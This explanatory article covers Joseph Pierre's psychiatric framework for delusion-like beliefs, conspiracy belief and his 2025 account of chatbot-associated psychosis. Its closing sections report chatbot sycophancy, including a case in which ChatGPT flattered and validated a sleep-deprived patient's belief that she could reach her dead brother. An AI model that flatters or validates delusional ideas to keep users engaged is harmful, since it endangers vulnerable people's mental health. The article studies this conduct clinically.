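# Joseph M. Pierre's framework of delusion-like beliefs and its application to beliefs formed with chatbots

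## What does Pierre mean by a delusion-like belief?

Joseph M. Pierre is a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, who has written since 2001 about the border between mental illness and ordinary belief. He uses the term "delusion-like belief" for a belief that resembles a delusion but falls short of one on closer examination. Conspiracy theories are his usual example, and some religious and political convictions also qualify. In his account, such beliefs lie on a continuum with the delusions of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality marked by delusions, hallucinations or disorganized thinking. Many people who hold them have no mental illness. Since 2025, he has applied these ideas to people who form grandiose or false beliefs while talking to AI chatbots.

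### The gap in the manual

Psychiatrists in the United States diagnose with the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, now in its fifth edition (DSM-5). Its glossary defines a delusion as "a false belief based on incorrect inference about external reality" that a person holds firmly even though nearly everyone else disagrees and there is plain proof against it. The definition excludes beliefs that other members of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept, such as articles of religious faith. A value judgment counts as a delusion only if it is too extreme to be credible.

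The glossary also defines an "overvalued idea" as an unreasonable belief that someone maintains "with less than delusional intensity", meaning the person can admit it may be untrue. This definition, too, excludes beliefs that the person's culture ordinarily accepts.

Neither definition covers a man who is completely certain of something false, whom no evidence moves, and who shares the belief with a few thousand others. His belief is neither a delusion nor an overvalued idea because his subculture accepts it, and he is also too certain for it to be an overvalued idea. Pierre criticized this gap in *Integrating Non-Psychiatric Models of Delusion-Like Beliefs into Forensic Psychiatric Assessment* (2019). Psychiatrists using the DSM have to decide whether a belief is a delusion, and they have little to say about beliefs that a subculture shares but that are extreme, disabling or tied to a crime.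 This is tolerable in a clinic, where doctors are used to ambiguity, but in court it tends to result in two experts giving opposite opinions.

The DSM's wording comes from the German psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers, who described three features of delusions: the patient is certain of the belief, counterarguments have no effect, and the content is impossible. Jaspers also held that other people cannot understand a true delusion.

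Psychiatrists still use certainty and resistance to argument as criteria for delusions, but impossibility has proved harder to apply. Pierre (2020) points out in *Forensic Psychiatry versus the Varieties of Delusion-Like Belief* that some beliefs can't be disproved, and that psychiatrists agreed poorly when they tried to rate which beliefs were possible. Earlier editions of the DSM gave special weight to "bizarre" delusions, meaning impossible ones, but the fifth edition does not. In practice, if a patient can find nobody who shares a belief, psychiatrists now take that as a sign that it is impossible and false.

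A well-known exception to this stand-in is *folie à deux*, which psychiatrists have described since the late nineteenth century. In these cases one person, usually the more passive of a pair, adopts the other's delusion. Doctors typically treated the second person by separating the two, which implied, as Pierre notes, that this person was more impressionable than ill. The DSM-5 no longer has a separate diagnosis for such cases. No one has settled how large a group must be before its agreement makes a strange belief normal.

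### Belief as a matter of degree

Pierre's solution comes from psychology. He considers how much of certain qualities each belief has, rather than sorting beliefs into kinds. His 2019 paper names three of these qualities. Conviction is how certain the person is, preoccupation is how much of their attention and time the belief takes up, and distress is how much it troubles them. A belief can be high in one quality and low in another. For example, someone may be quite sure that aliens have visited the Earth but rarely think about it.

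Aliens are in fact one of his own examples. In an interview published in January 2026, *Delusions, Conspiracies, and False Beliefs*, he observes that lots of people profess a belief in angels or aliens. They don't dwell on it or feel strongly about it, they do nothing about it, and when pressed they concede some doubt. He wouldn't call that delusional. A person who is convinced, can't stop thinking about it and feels compelled to act is much closer to a delusion, though the subject matter is the same. (In the interview his list runs to conviction, preoccupation, action and emotional investment, so its membership is not quite fixed.)

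Pierre recommends three instruments that expert witnesses could use to place a belief on the continuum "without the necessity of pinpoint categorization". He doesn't specify a score at which a belief becomes a delusion. The Peters et al. Delusional Inventory, designed for the general population, asks people about a range of unusual beliefs and has them rate the ones they endorse for distress, preoccupation and conviction. The Brown Assessment of Beliefs Scale and the Conviction of Delusional Beliefs Scale focus on how firmly a person holds a belief.

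Part of the case for a continuum rests on surveys. The 2019 paper cites studies of general-population samples in which the rate of delusions and delusion-like beliefs ranged from 1.3 to 91 percent. One found paranoid ideas in 47 percent of respondents, and others found paranormal beliefs in 66 to 79 percent. The range reflects how loosely researchers defined these beliefs as much as what respondents believed. This helps Pierre's case, because if a small change of definition can make most of the population count as having delusion-like beliefs, there is probably no natural boundary between those beliefs and ordinary ones. The dimensions also have a practical use. *Preoccupation and distress are relevant dimensions in delusional beliefs* (2012) starts from the premise that conviction, preoccupation and distress can distinguish people who need care from those whose unusual beliefs simply come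 from their culture.

Pierre first applied the approach to religion. In *Faith or Delusion?* (2001), he proposed assessing an individual believer's conviction, preoccupation and "extension" (how far a belief spreads into the rest of a person's life) instead of the belief's content. He accepted neither Freud's view that all religious belief is delusional nor the DSM's exemption of religious doctrine. When he returned to the argument in 2019, he replaced extension with distress. Two members of one congregation, for example, might both believe that God guides them. One prays in the morning and goes to work, while the other has stopped sleeping, sees instructions in every street sign and has lost a job over the belief. A psychiatrist who looked only at what they believe would have to call both deluded or neither. Pierre's dimensions distinguish them, as does the belief's effect on functioning,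 which he thought might matter more than its content.

### The guidelines he adds

A continuum does not tell a clinician what to do in a particular case, and by 2020 Pierre was supplementing it. In a blog post that year, *Delusion-Like Beliefs*, he says that continuum models can help "along with some categorical guidelines". Delusions are false, whereas delusion-like beliefs may turn out to be true. Delusions are also usually unshared, based on the person's own subjective experience, and self-referential, meaning that they concern the believer's own role or importance. Delusion-like beliefs usually have none of these three features. People mostly learn them, from misinformation or deliberate disinformation.

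Falsity is the weakest of the four in practice, and Pierre concedes in the 2026 interview that many beliefs can't be tested. Self-reference is the most useful, because it explains why other people don't share a person's delusion. In Pierre's example, a man who believes in a second coming can find millions who agree with him, but a man who believes that God has appointed him the Messiah will have trouble finding even one.

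In 2021 Pierre turned the guidelines into three questions for clinicians. The first is what evidence the person has for the belief. Someone with a delusion tends to point to an odd experience, while a conspiracy believer can usually name a website or a video. The second is whether the belief is self-referential. The third is whether the two kinds of belief overlap, which he added because a person can have both at once. For example, people who believe in "gang stalking" think that an organized network is watching and harassing them in particular. Pierre writes that such beliefs are textbook paranoid delusions when taken individually, yet the believers have found one another online and confirm each other's accounts. The clinician has to separate the general claim about surveillance, which many people share, from the claim that the surveillance is aimed at this patient.

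These guidelines fit poorly with the continuum. In the 2019 paper Pierre cites his 2001 argument that dimensions separate religious delusion from faith better than content or sharing does, and he extends it to delusion-like beliefs generally, "regardless of theme". Yet the guidelines rely on both content (whether a belief is about the believer) and sharing (whether others hold it). In the same paper he even calls shareability "vital" to classifying these beliefs. The inconsistency, if it is one, was already present in *Faith or Delusion?*, where he wrote that sharing can make an idiosyncratic belief normal but allowed that whole subcultures might be delusional.

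The problem comes up in the 2026 interview, where Pierre says that pathology depends more on how people believe something than on what they believe. His interviewer then brings up the man who in 2016 drove from North Carolina to a Washington pizzeria and opened fire, convinced that politicians were running a pedophile ring there. The man had strong conviction and emotional investment, and he acted on his belief, but as far as anyone knows he was not psychotic. Pierre distinguishes the belief from a delusion by appealing to self-reference. The man wanted to rescue children and did not think anyone was after him. The story mattered to him as a Christian and a father, which Pierre calls "self-relevant consequentiality", but it was not about him. Pierre adds that many people found the story believable, which he also takes as evidence that the belief was not a delusion.

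The two approaches are compatible if they describe different things. The dimensions measure how strong a hold a belief has on someone, and so how much trouble to expect from it. Self-reference, sharing and origin help determine what kind of belief it is. On this reading, the gunman's belief was delusion-like even though it had a very strong hold on him. Pierre has not made this distinction himself, though he comes close when he pairs continuum models with categorical guidelines. He also treats self-reference as a matter of degree: the more a person's paranoia is about himself, the more likely it is that his belief has become a delusion.

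Still, if self-reference counts, then what a person believes matters too, and the line about "how" rather than "what" is too strong. Pierre also gives no rule for cases where the two sets of criteria conflict. Suppose a woman half suspects that her neighbors are spying on her, and can laugh about it. The guidelines lean toward calling her belief a delusion because it is self-referential and unshared, while the continuum leans away from it because she holds the belief without much conviction.

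### Anders Breivik

Pierre's most detailed test case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian who killed 77 people in and near Oslo on July 22, 2011. *Anders Breivik* (Rahman, Resnick and Harry, 2016) describes the psychiatric dispute. A first team of court-appointed evaluators diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia and considered him legally insane. After a public outcry, the court appointed a second team, which found him sane. Both teams found pathological grandiosity but no hallucinations or grossly disorganized behavior. The disagreement was therefore largely about his beliefs, and it affected whether he could be punished, because Norwegian law exempts a person who was psychotic at the time of the act from punishment.

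Those beliefs fall into two groups. Hours before the attacks, Breivik e-mailed several thousand people a 1,500-page compendium, large parts of it copied from other writers, in which he attacked multiculturalism, Marxism and the Norwegian Labor Party. By Pierre's guidelines, these views are delusion-like at most, because others on the far right shared them, he had learned them from texts, and they concerned Europe rather than himself. But Breivik also claimed that he held a command in the Knights Templar, that he was saving Christianity and that he would one day rule Norway as regent. Investigators found no convincing evidence that any such order existed in 2011. Pierre stresses that nobody else is known to have shared these claims about Breivik's own rank and destiny, and suggests that they may have driven him to act.

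The court sided with the second team, holding that the first evaluators should have consulted experts on right-wing ideology before judging Breivik's grandiosity culturally implausible. Pierre thinks this reasoning can lead evaluators to miss a delusion within a shared ideology. The first evaluators saw Breivik's case that way, describing his extremism as "a repository of his delusions". Pierre also cites an account in which the diagnosis changed because Breivik's conviction about his own role had faded between examinations, not because anyone discovered that his politics were common.

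None of this proves that Breivik was deluded. The second team attributed his grandiosity to a severe narcissistic personality disorder combined with compulsive lying. If he was lying about the Knights Templar, he had no conviction for a scale to measure, and the question of delusion does not arise. Pierre's separation of the two groups shows only that the fact that thousands of people feared Muslim immigration is not evidence about whether Breivik sincerely thought he would rule Norway.

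### The rival proposal

Tahir Rahman, a forensic psychiatrist, and his co-authors drew a different lesson from the case. They wanted a clearer distinction, and in the 2016 article they proposed a new category, the "extreme overvalued belief". They based it on the overvalued idea, which the German neuropsychiatrist Carl Wernicke introduced in 1892. Wernicke's overvalued idea, unlike the DSM's, could be shared by several people. An extreme overvalued belief is one that others in the person's cultural, religious or subcultural group also hold. The believer has an intense emotional commitment to it, and relishes, amplifies and defends it. Over time the belief becomes more dominant, more refined and harder to challenge, and the believer may become violent in its service.

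The proposal is meant to fill the gap in the DSM by naming beliefs that are both strongly held and shared. There is also a clinical argument for it. Antipsychotic drugs can weaken the delusions of schizophrenia but do little for anorexia, which British textbooks class as a disorder of overvalued ideas, so a doctor who confuses delusions with overvalued ideas may prescribe the wrong treatment.

Any belief can count as "shared" if it is described generally enough, which is the difficulty that Pierre's Messiah example brings out. John Hinckley Jr. shot President Reagan in the hope of winning the actress Jodie Foster. Rahman, Meloy and Bauer (2019), in *Extreme Overvalued Belief and the Legacy of Carl Wernicke*, treat his belief as shared because many people have passionate feelings about celebrities. But very few of those people expect to win a film star's love by shooting a president.

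Rahman, Hartz and colleagues (2020), in *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs*, then tested whether psychiatrists could apply the category. They wrote 12 short fictional cases, most involving a crime or a threat of one, with four each for delusion, obsession (intrusive, unwanted thoughts that the person resists) and extreme overvalued belief. At a 2018 workshop, 109 forensic psychiatrists read the three definitions and picked the one that fitted each case. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.91 for extreme overvalued belief, 0.99 for delusion and 0.98 for obsession.

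Pierre argues that the cases were too easy for these numbers to show what they seem to. In one, a man who stabs his neighbor, believing the neighbor is a space alien, also has disorganized speech and has covered his windows with trash bags and duct tape. In another, a man who plants bombs at a computer factory has no psychiatric history and attends the meetings of a group that advocates violence to save the planet. A reader could sort these two without thinking about the definition of a delusion. None of the 12 cases involved a shared delusion or a person who functions fairly well apart from a single delusion, although those are the patients experts disagree about. Pierre notes that in earlier research, agreement on delusions averaged a kappa of 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.24.

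The study contains some support for Pierre. In one of the overvalued-belief cases, a man releases sarin on a subway, and his whole church believes that souls travel to the planet Jupiter. The belief was bizarre but shared, so the clues conflicted, and kappa dropped to 0.73. This is only one vignette, and the older studies had different designs, but it is the closest in the set to a hard case, and its kappa was close to the older average.

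His other main objection concerns the word "extreme". In the vignettes, the word describes the crime, and an extreme overvalued belief is no more intense than a delusion. A definition that relies on violence cannot explain why one believer becomes violent when thousands of others with the same belief never do. Pierre would reserve "extreme" for the degree of unwarranted conviction. He also suspects a prosecutorial bias, since the category seems designed to keep such beliefs out of an insanity defense, and he wonders why a glossary of symptoms should include a category whose own proponents hardly regard it as a symptom.

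Rahman and colleagues had conceded much of this in the study. They wrote the vignettes expecting high agreement and acknowledge that this introduced bias. They forced participants to choose among three pathological categories, with no option for a normal belief. They grant that the crime is the extreme element, and that their results don't explain why only some believers offend. They also allow that one person might have both delusions and extreme overvalued beliefs, which would be compatible with Pierre's reading of Breivik. In their 2019 article, however, they state that Breivik had no delusions.

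In a letter that September, Rahman (2020) answered Pierre's legal point by arguing that concise definitions might also benefit defendants who really are psychotic. This is fair, since clear definitions can also stop a court from mistaking a psychotic defendant for a fanatic. Rahman took Pierre's call for other disciplines as a criticism of checklist diagnosis, and recommended a method from Johns Hopkins that classifies disorders by cause. He didn't address the easy vignettes or the figure of 0.69. He also claimed that the group had shown how its definitions can clarify insanity trials, which goes well beyond what a clicker survey on invented cases can show. Rahman and Abugel (2024) have since expanded the proposal into a book, *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs*.

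Pierre has the stronger argument about the study, but his own guidelines have a similar weakness. In his commentary, he does not test whether psychiatrists who ask about self-reference and personal experience would agree on a case like Breivik's any more often than the two Norwegian teams did.

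## Why do people without mental illness come to hold such beliefs?

Pierre thinks most people reach these beliefs by applying ordinary reasoning to bad information. He bases this partly on how common the beliefs are.

### How common they are

The range of 1.3 to 91 percent that Pierre cited in 2019 for the "general population" comes partly from surveys of narrower groups. The 47 percent figure for paranoid ideas, for instance, comes from a survey of college students. *Integrating Non-Psychiatric Models of Delusion-Like Beliefs into Forensic Psychiatric Assessment* also cites a nationally representative survey in which half of Americans believed at least one conspiracy theory.

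A survey of Canadian doctors in training shows how such a wide range can arise. In *Psychotic‐like experiences and associated factors in resident physicians*, 56.7 percent of the doctors reported at least one psychotic-like experience in the past three months, but only 1.3 percent reached the screening cut-off for a psychotic disorder on the same questions. Nearly a third had felt that some people are not what they seem to be, a belief that can be accurate, while only 3.6 percent had felt that there was a conspiracy against them. *Psychotic experiences in university students* (Werbeloff and Sobol, 2024) cites a pooled estimate from 2013 that puts the prevalence of psychotic experiences short of illness at 7.2 percent.

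Figures for conspiracy belief vary for similar reasons. *Conspiratorial thinking in a 50-state survey of American adults* (Perlis, Uslu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 123,781 people online. After weighting, 78.6 percent agreed at least somewhat with one or more of four conspiratorial ideas, and 19 percent agreed with all four. The sample was not random, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Verasight's *Do people believe hidden plots shape major events?* (2026) asked 1,000 American adults about one statement, that secret plots produce many important events. Thirty percent agreed, most of them only "somewhat", and fewer than 5 percent agreed strongly.

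All this supports Pierre's claim that conspiracy belief is common. It is weaker evidence that people hold these beliefs firmly, since many of them would score low on the dimensions in his framework.

### Biases and odd experiences

Pierre's explanation starts with habits of thought that everyone has. One is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and accept evidence for what one already believes. Another is jumping to conclusions, or settling on an answer after seeing very little evidence. Researchers have linked this habit to both clinical delusions and delusion-like ideas in healthy people.

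Such habits may survive because they are useful. According to error-management theory, which Pierre cites, a bias that produces false beliefs can still be useful if the mistakes it prevents are worse than the ones it causes. For example, someone who assumes that a rustle in the grass is a snake will usually be wrong but will seldom be bitten. *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, a philosophical paper on delusions and conspiracy beliefs, likewise holds that the relevant biases are widespread among healthy people and can be adaptive.

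*Delusion-like cognitive biases predict conspiracy theory belief* (Dolan, 2025) describes two online surveys in which Peter Frost, a psychologist at Southern New Hampshire University, and his students looked for these biases in conspiracy believers. They used the Cognitive Biases Questionnaire for Psychosis, which Pierre had suggested to expert witnesses in 2019. Among 200 people, jumping to conclusions correlated at 0.67 with a general tendency to believe conspiracy theories (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). Among another 182, it correlated at 0.57 with belief in 14 specific theories. Frost recruited through social media, and he acknowledges that conspiracy theories could instead be making people worse at weighing evidence.

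The surveys also pose a slight problem for Pierre's explanation. The next strongest correlate in both was anomalous perception, or perceiving things that aren't there. This would be expected in people with a mild leaning toward psychosis, but it is harder to explain if they have only read misinformation online. Pierre's general answer to such findings, in *When Are Conspiracy Beliefs Pathological?*, is that believers and nonbelievers differ in how much of these traits they have, not in kind.

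Odd experiences have a larger role in the two-factor model, which cognitive scientists developed to explain delusions. One factor is a strange perception, emotion or bodily feeling, which explains why an unlikely idea occurs to someone. The other is a fault in evaluating the idea, which explains why the person keeps believing it. For example, a man who looks at his wife and feels none of the usual familiarity might think that she is an impostor. Most people would drop the thought because a bad night's sleep is a much more likely explanation, but a man with a delusion does not.

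In Pierre's version of the two-factor model, the fault in evaluation can be an ordinary bias, so people with no disorder of reasoning can also form delusion-like beliefs. Philosophers still disagree about whether delusions require a second factor. On the rival one-factor theory, an experience can be so strange that normal reasoning about it produces a delusion. *One-Factor versus Two-Factor Theory of Delusion* (Nie, 2025) argues that the evidence favors two factors. Pierre called the two-factor model unvalidated in 2020 and used it only as an analogy.

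### Mistrust, then misinformation

Many conspiracy believers have had no odd experience that needs explaining. Pierre proposed a two-component model in 2020 to account for their beliefs. The first component concerns why someone looks for an alternative explanation, and the second concerns why that person comes to believe a particular one.

In Pierre's view, the first component is epistemic mistrust, or distrust of authoritative sources of information, which leads people to look for other explanations. It can be limited to some sources, so that a person distrusts drug companies but trusts the weather service. It can also be reasonable. Pierre gives the example of Black Americans' mistrust of medicine, which he connects to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. The second component is misinformation processing.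 Someone who no longer believes the official account searches for another, guided by confirmation bias, and can find conspiracy theories already in circulation.

Ruth, an invented example, lives in a town where the water company said for years that the water was safe, then admitted that it contained lead. When the town council says that a new 5G phone mast is safe, she understandably doesn't believe it, since officials have misled her before. She searches online for "5G health cover-up", a phrase that favors one kind of answer. She watches a retired engineer's videos from the results but skips the regulator's statement because she no longer trusts regulators. The video site then recommends similar videos. By the tenth, the claims are familiar, and familiar claims feel truer. Within a month she believes that phone companies are hiding the harm.

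As Pierre puts it, people like Ruth are "looking for answers", and they find them in stories that others have already written rather than by really theorizing themselves. What Ruth has read also makes her trust the council even less, which reinforces the process.

The model explains less well why Ruth's neighbors, who drank the same water, mostly don't worry about the mast. Pierre attributes this to individual differences, such as the need for certainty or a lack of analytic thinking, but he set out to reduce the importance of psychological traits like these.

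Pierre's first component, mistrust, also risks being circular. He criticizes researchers who explain belief in conspiracy theories by a "conspiracist" outlook, because this amounts to saying that some people like conspiracy theories. But by his own definition a conspiracy theory rejects the official account, so it is unsurprising that people who believe one mistrust official accounts. To show that mistrust causes such beliefs, researchers would have to show that it comes first, and much of the evidence Pierre cites is correlational.

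### What the internet changed

In the abstract for his talk *Conspiracy Theory Beliefs*, Pierre says that the prevalence of belief in conspiracy theories has hardly changed in a century, though he thinks these beliefs have had greater consequences in the past decade. If he is right, the internet's main effect has not been to create more believers.

In his 2019 paper, Pierre also writes that false news spreads faster and farther online than true news, and that looking up an explanation can give people the impression that they understand it. He adds that like-minded users gather in echo chambers and that algorithms create "filter bubbles" by showing people more of what they already like. But he concedes that recent studies suggest researchers had overestimated how much these keep people from seeing opposing views.

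This concession does little to weaken the model he published a year later. Ruth saw the regulator's statement but skipped it. Her mistrust explains why the statement didn't persuade her, whether or not an algorithm was also filtering out other information.

The internet had a larger effect on beliefs that people once held alone, such as the belief in gang stalking. People who hold this belief call themselves "targeted individuals" and believe they are subjected to mind control as well as surveillance. Pierre notes that they typically reject a psychiatric diagnosis and that their online community supports them in this. He also notes that people with such beliefs committed several mass shootings in the decade before 2020.

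Unlike Ruth, who started with mistrust and then picked up a story about the world, a targeted individual usually starts with the experience of being watched, then finds a name for it and other people who report the same thing. Their agreement doesn't show that the person learned the belief from them, so whether a belief is shared becomes a poorer guide to whether it is a delusion. Pierre still thinks that sharing should count against calling a belief a delusion, but he accepts that online communities make it much harder to tell delusions from delusion-like beliefs.

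He sees the same problem with Morgellons syndrome, in which people believe that fibers are coming out of their skin. Doctors generally regard it as a form of delusional parasitosis (a false belief that one is infested) that has spread online, though some investigators argue that it is a real skin disease.

### When a belief becomes an identity

Ruth might never go further than watching videos. In his book *False* (2025), Pierre describes people whose commitment escalates. Some become "true believers", whose belief has fused with their identity. Others become "activists", who feel they have to act on the belief and may defend it with violence.

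Suppose Ruth joins a campaign against the mast. It takes up her weekends, her old friends stop calling, and her new ones all share her belief. If she now decided that the mast was harmless, she would lose her new friends and her picture of herself as someone who saw through a lie. A rebuttal that might have persuaded her in the first week now feels like an insult. In 2020, Pierre made a similar point about terrorists, that when people hold a value sacred, a threat to the belief is a threat to who they are. Some activists have also set fire to phone towers because they believed that 5G caused COVID-19.

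Escalation of this kind is probably unusual. *People do change their beliefs about conspiracy theories* measured agreement with a list of theories in repeated surveys. Between the first survey and the seventh, agreement that phone companies were covering up the health risks of 5G fell from 11.6 to 10.3 percent, while agreement that governments and drug companies hide the harm of vaccines rose from 5.8 to 8.8 percent. Individuals did not often change their minds, so these totals don't conceal many shifts in opposite directions. The study measured agreement rather than identity, so it can't show how many believers became activists.

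### Is it a disorder?

In *Conspiracy Theory Belief* (2023), Pierre argues that widespread conspiracy belief is not an illness of the individual. He applies Jerome Wakefield's definition of a mental disorder as a "harmful dysfunction", meaning a condition that does harm because some mental mechanism fails to do its natural job. Conspiracy beliefs sometimes do harm, as the burned phone towers show, but belief in a flat Earth is mostly harmless. Pierre finds no dysfunction, because confirmation bias and motivated reasoning (reasoning toward the answer one wants) affect everyone to some degree. He instead blames a society in which people have lost trust in authorities and misinformation is everywhere.

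The part about dysfunction is the weaker half of this argument. Pierre says that the number of believers should be enough to show that their beliefs are normal, but tooth decay is common and is still a disease. A difference of degree doesn't rule out a disorder either. Everyone has blood pressure, and doctors still treat it when it is too high. Pierre also places delusions on the same continuum, so if a difference of degree means that nothing has malfunctioned in Ruth, he needs another reason to say that something has malfunctioned in a patient with a delusion.

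Some philosophers accept that nothing need have malfunctioned even in patients with delusions. Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett (2024), in *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions*, argue that conspiracy beliefs and delusions confined to one theme should be judged alike, and that neither should count as pathological. Pierre, who works with patients hospitalized for psychosis, does not go that far. He objects to views of mental illness that ignore biology, and he allows that calling the most committed true believers and activists individually pathological "may yet be justified".

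In *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories*, Noordhof (2025) places conspiracy beliefs closer to delusions by comparing how badly people reason. He considers theories with at least one of four features: they contradict a well-supported official account, they go against most independent experts, they neutralize contrary evidence, or they are loose enough to fit almost anything that happens. Noordhof argues that believing such a theory while aware of the feature is a mistake unless strong evidence outweighs it.

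Noordhof then compares these believers with people who have a delusion on a single theme, like the man who thinks his wife is an impostor. That man is trying to explain something he has felt, and people normally trust their own experience over what others tell them. Ruth is relying only on what others tell her, and she has chosen to trust the less reliable people. By Noordhof's reasoning, she may be at least as irrational as the man is.

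This also challenges the idea that society is mainly to blame. Widespread misinformation in the town can explain why Ruth stopped believing the council, but it is a poorer excuse for believing the engineer, because someone who can't tell which source to trust ought to stay undecided. Pierre can reply that confirmation bias explains why she didn't, and it probably does, but she was still mistaken, even if the mistake is common.

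Noordhof's comparison leaves out the wide-ranging delusions common in schizophrenia, and he would excuse someone who heard the theory from a doctor she had good reason to trust. He also says he does not want to pathologize conspiracy believers, so he and Pierre could agree that Ruth is not ill but disagree about how much she is to blame.

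## How does Pierre explain false beliefs formed in chatbot conversations?

In 2025 newspapers began reporting on people who lost touch with reality during long conversations with chatbots, which became popularly known as "AI psychosis". Pierre prefers three narrower terms, which he explained that August in an interview with Yang and Young for the American broadcaster PBS. AI-associated psychosis means only that psychotic symptoms appear in someone who is using a chatbot. In AI-exacerbated psychosis, chatbot use worsens a mental health problem the person already had. In AI-induced psychosis, chatbot use brings on psychosis in someone with no significant history of such problems. Pierre thinks exacerbation and induction both happen, but that exacerbation is probably much more common.

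Pierre had seen a handful of cases, mostly involving delusions rather than hallucinations. Some of these patients had long-standing illnesses that had become worse, and a few had no history of substantial mental health problems. He assumes that cases without such a history are fairly rare, since so many people use chatbots and the press had reported so few cases. But he works mainly in a hospital, where he would seldom see someone who picked up a strange belief from a chatbot and carried on with life.

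His colleague Karthik Sarma suggests that heavy chatbot use may instead be a symptom. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, López González quotes his comparison to a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, although the showers don't cause the mania. Of Pierre's three terms, only "AI-associated" covers this possibility. Sarma is also more doubtful than Pierre that chatbots induce psychosis. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, from fall 2026, he says a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no risk factors or underlying vulnerability, but that nobody knows for sure. He and Pierre may not disagree, because a person can be vulnerable to psychosis without a psychiatric history.

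### How agreement becomes conviction

In *You're Not Crazy* (2025), Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues describe how a conversation with a chatbot might produce a delusion. They build on the work of the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard, who speculated in 2023 that chatbots could produce delusions in people prone to psychosis.

Their explanation starts with people's tendency to treat a computer that answers in text as if it were a person. They can also become attached to it. Researchers call this the ELIZA effect, after a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which is known as sycophancy, because companies design them to be engaging. Both ideas are new to Pierre's account of false belief. His earlier work was about websites, videos and other believers, none of which adjust to the individual.

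Pierre also discussed sycophancy in *Can AI chatbots validate delusional thinking?* (2025), an opinion essay in the BMJ, a medical journal. According to López González's summary, he argued that chatbots may encourage delusions by validating what users feel. He also noted that, because chatbots make many errors, people have compared them to a Ouija board or a "psychic's con". The comparisons are apt because people who use a Ouija board or consult a psychic unknowingly supply much of the message.

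Pierre uses his earlier framework to explain how a chatbot's agreement affects the user. Confirmation bias led Ruth to skip the regulator's statement, but she could only choose from what others had already written. A chatbot generates support in response to whatever the user has just typed. Pierre and colleagues call this a possible new form of "confirmation bias on steroids", a phrase from Pierre's book *False*. They think it could weaken a person's grip on reality when the questions are metaphysical.

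Users may then start to prefer the chatbot to friends and relatives, who are more likely to object. Pierre and colleagues cite a survey in which up to a third of teenagers found conversations with chatbots more satisfying than those with people. This situation resembles the echo chambers in Pierre's 2019 paper, except that an echo chamber involves other people.

Pierre adds two new warning signs. Immersion is long, intense use that crowds out human contact and often sleep and meals. He described it to Yang and Young as a "dose effect", meaning the risk rises with the amount of use. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told the same program that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which would be one reason for such an effect. Lost sleep would be another, since sleep deprivation is a known risk factor for psychosis. So even if heavy users have more delusions, the conversations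 may not be the cause.

The other warning sign is deification, or treating a chatbot as a superhuman or godlike intelligence. Pierre objects that chatbots generate plausible text and are not designed to be accurate. The case report cites experiments in which people overestimated the accuracy of chatbot answers, and a finding that people trust language models because they think the models are intelligent, not because they think of them as human. If so, the ELIZA effect explains why users become attached to a chatbot, but explaining why they believe it requires something closer to deification.

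Sarma's group is developing a questionnaire on similar topics. According to UCSF Magazine, it asks whether people prefer the chatbot's company to that of family and friends, how often they believe AI over a human expert, and whether they think the chatbot has feelings or consciousness. Sarma says that no single answer is necessarily a problem, but that the combination may be concerning.

### The case of Ms. A

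*You're Not Crazy* is mainly a report on one patient, and its authors describe it as one of the first of its kind in the psychiatric literature. Ms. A was a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, generalized anxiety disorder and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She took venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and methylphenidate, a stimulant. She had never had psychosis or mania. Her mother had an anxiety disorder, and her maternal grandfather had obsessive-compulsive disorder. She had worked with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and understood them well, but she had never used a chatbot.

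She first used a chatbot after being on call had left her with a "36-hour sleep deficit". She asked GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, some mundane questions and others about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. She wondered whether he had left behind an AI copy of himself that she was "supposed to find" and could talk to. During another sleepless night, she pressed the chatbot to "unlock" information about him, gave it more details and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy".

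ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" of him was not possible. But it also produced a long list of "digital footprints" from his life online. It told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life", and that she could build an AI that would sound like him. As she became more convinced, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." It then described a door that was waiting for her to knock in the right rhythm.

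Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganized, with rapid speech and racing ideas. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors withheld the stimulant, tapered the venlafaxine and tried three antipsychotic drugs in turn. Her delusions resolved completely while she was taking the third, cariprazine, with a sedative as needed for sleep. She went home after seven days with a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis, though her doctors had not ruled out bipolar disorder.

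Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted both her earlier drugs. She also went back to ChatGPT, which she named Alfred after Batman's butler. She told it to give her psychotherapy and talked to it at length about whether a man liked her. By then ChatGPT had switched her to a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after her discharge, she lost sleep while traveling by air, and the delusion about her brother returned. She also believed that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She was readmitted to the hospital, responded to cariprazine again and left after three days. She planned to use ChatGPT only for work.

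### Did the chatbot cause her psychosis?

Pierre and colleagues give arguments for and against the idea that chatbots cause delusions. Ms. A had a mood disorder, took a stimulant, had barely slept and described herself as prone to "magical thinking". They think she had either brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis fueled partly by lack of sleep, and both can occur without a chatbot. Her second episode arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. They also note that delusions have long incorporated the technology of the day. Some patients may therefore have delusions about chatbots simply because chatbots are now common, and the press coverage may partly reflect a moral panic.

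The main evidence that ChatGPT did contribute to Ms. A's delusions is her chat logs. ChatGPT's replies gave her new material and reassurance while her belief was forming. Some people with psychosis believe that the television is sending them messages, but it does not respond to them as ChatGPT did to Ms. A. The authors conclude that the chatbot played "a facilitating or mediating role" in her delusions.

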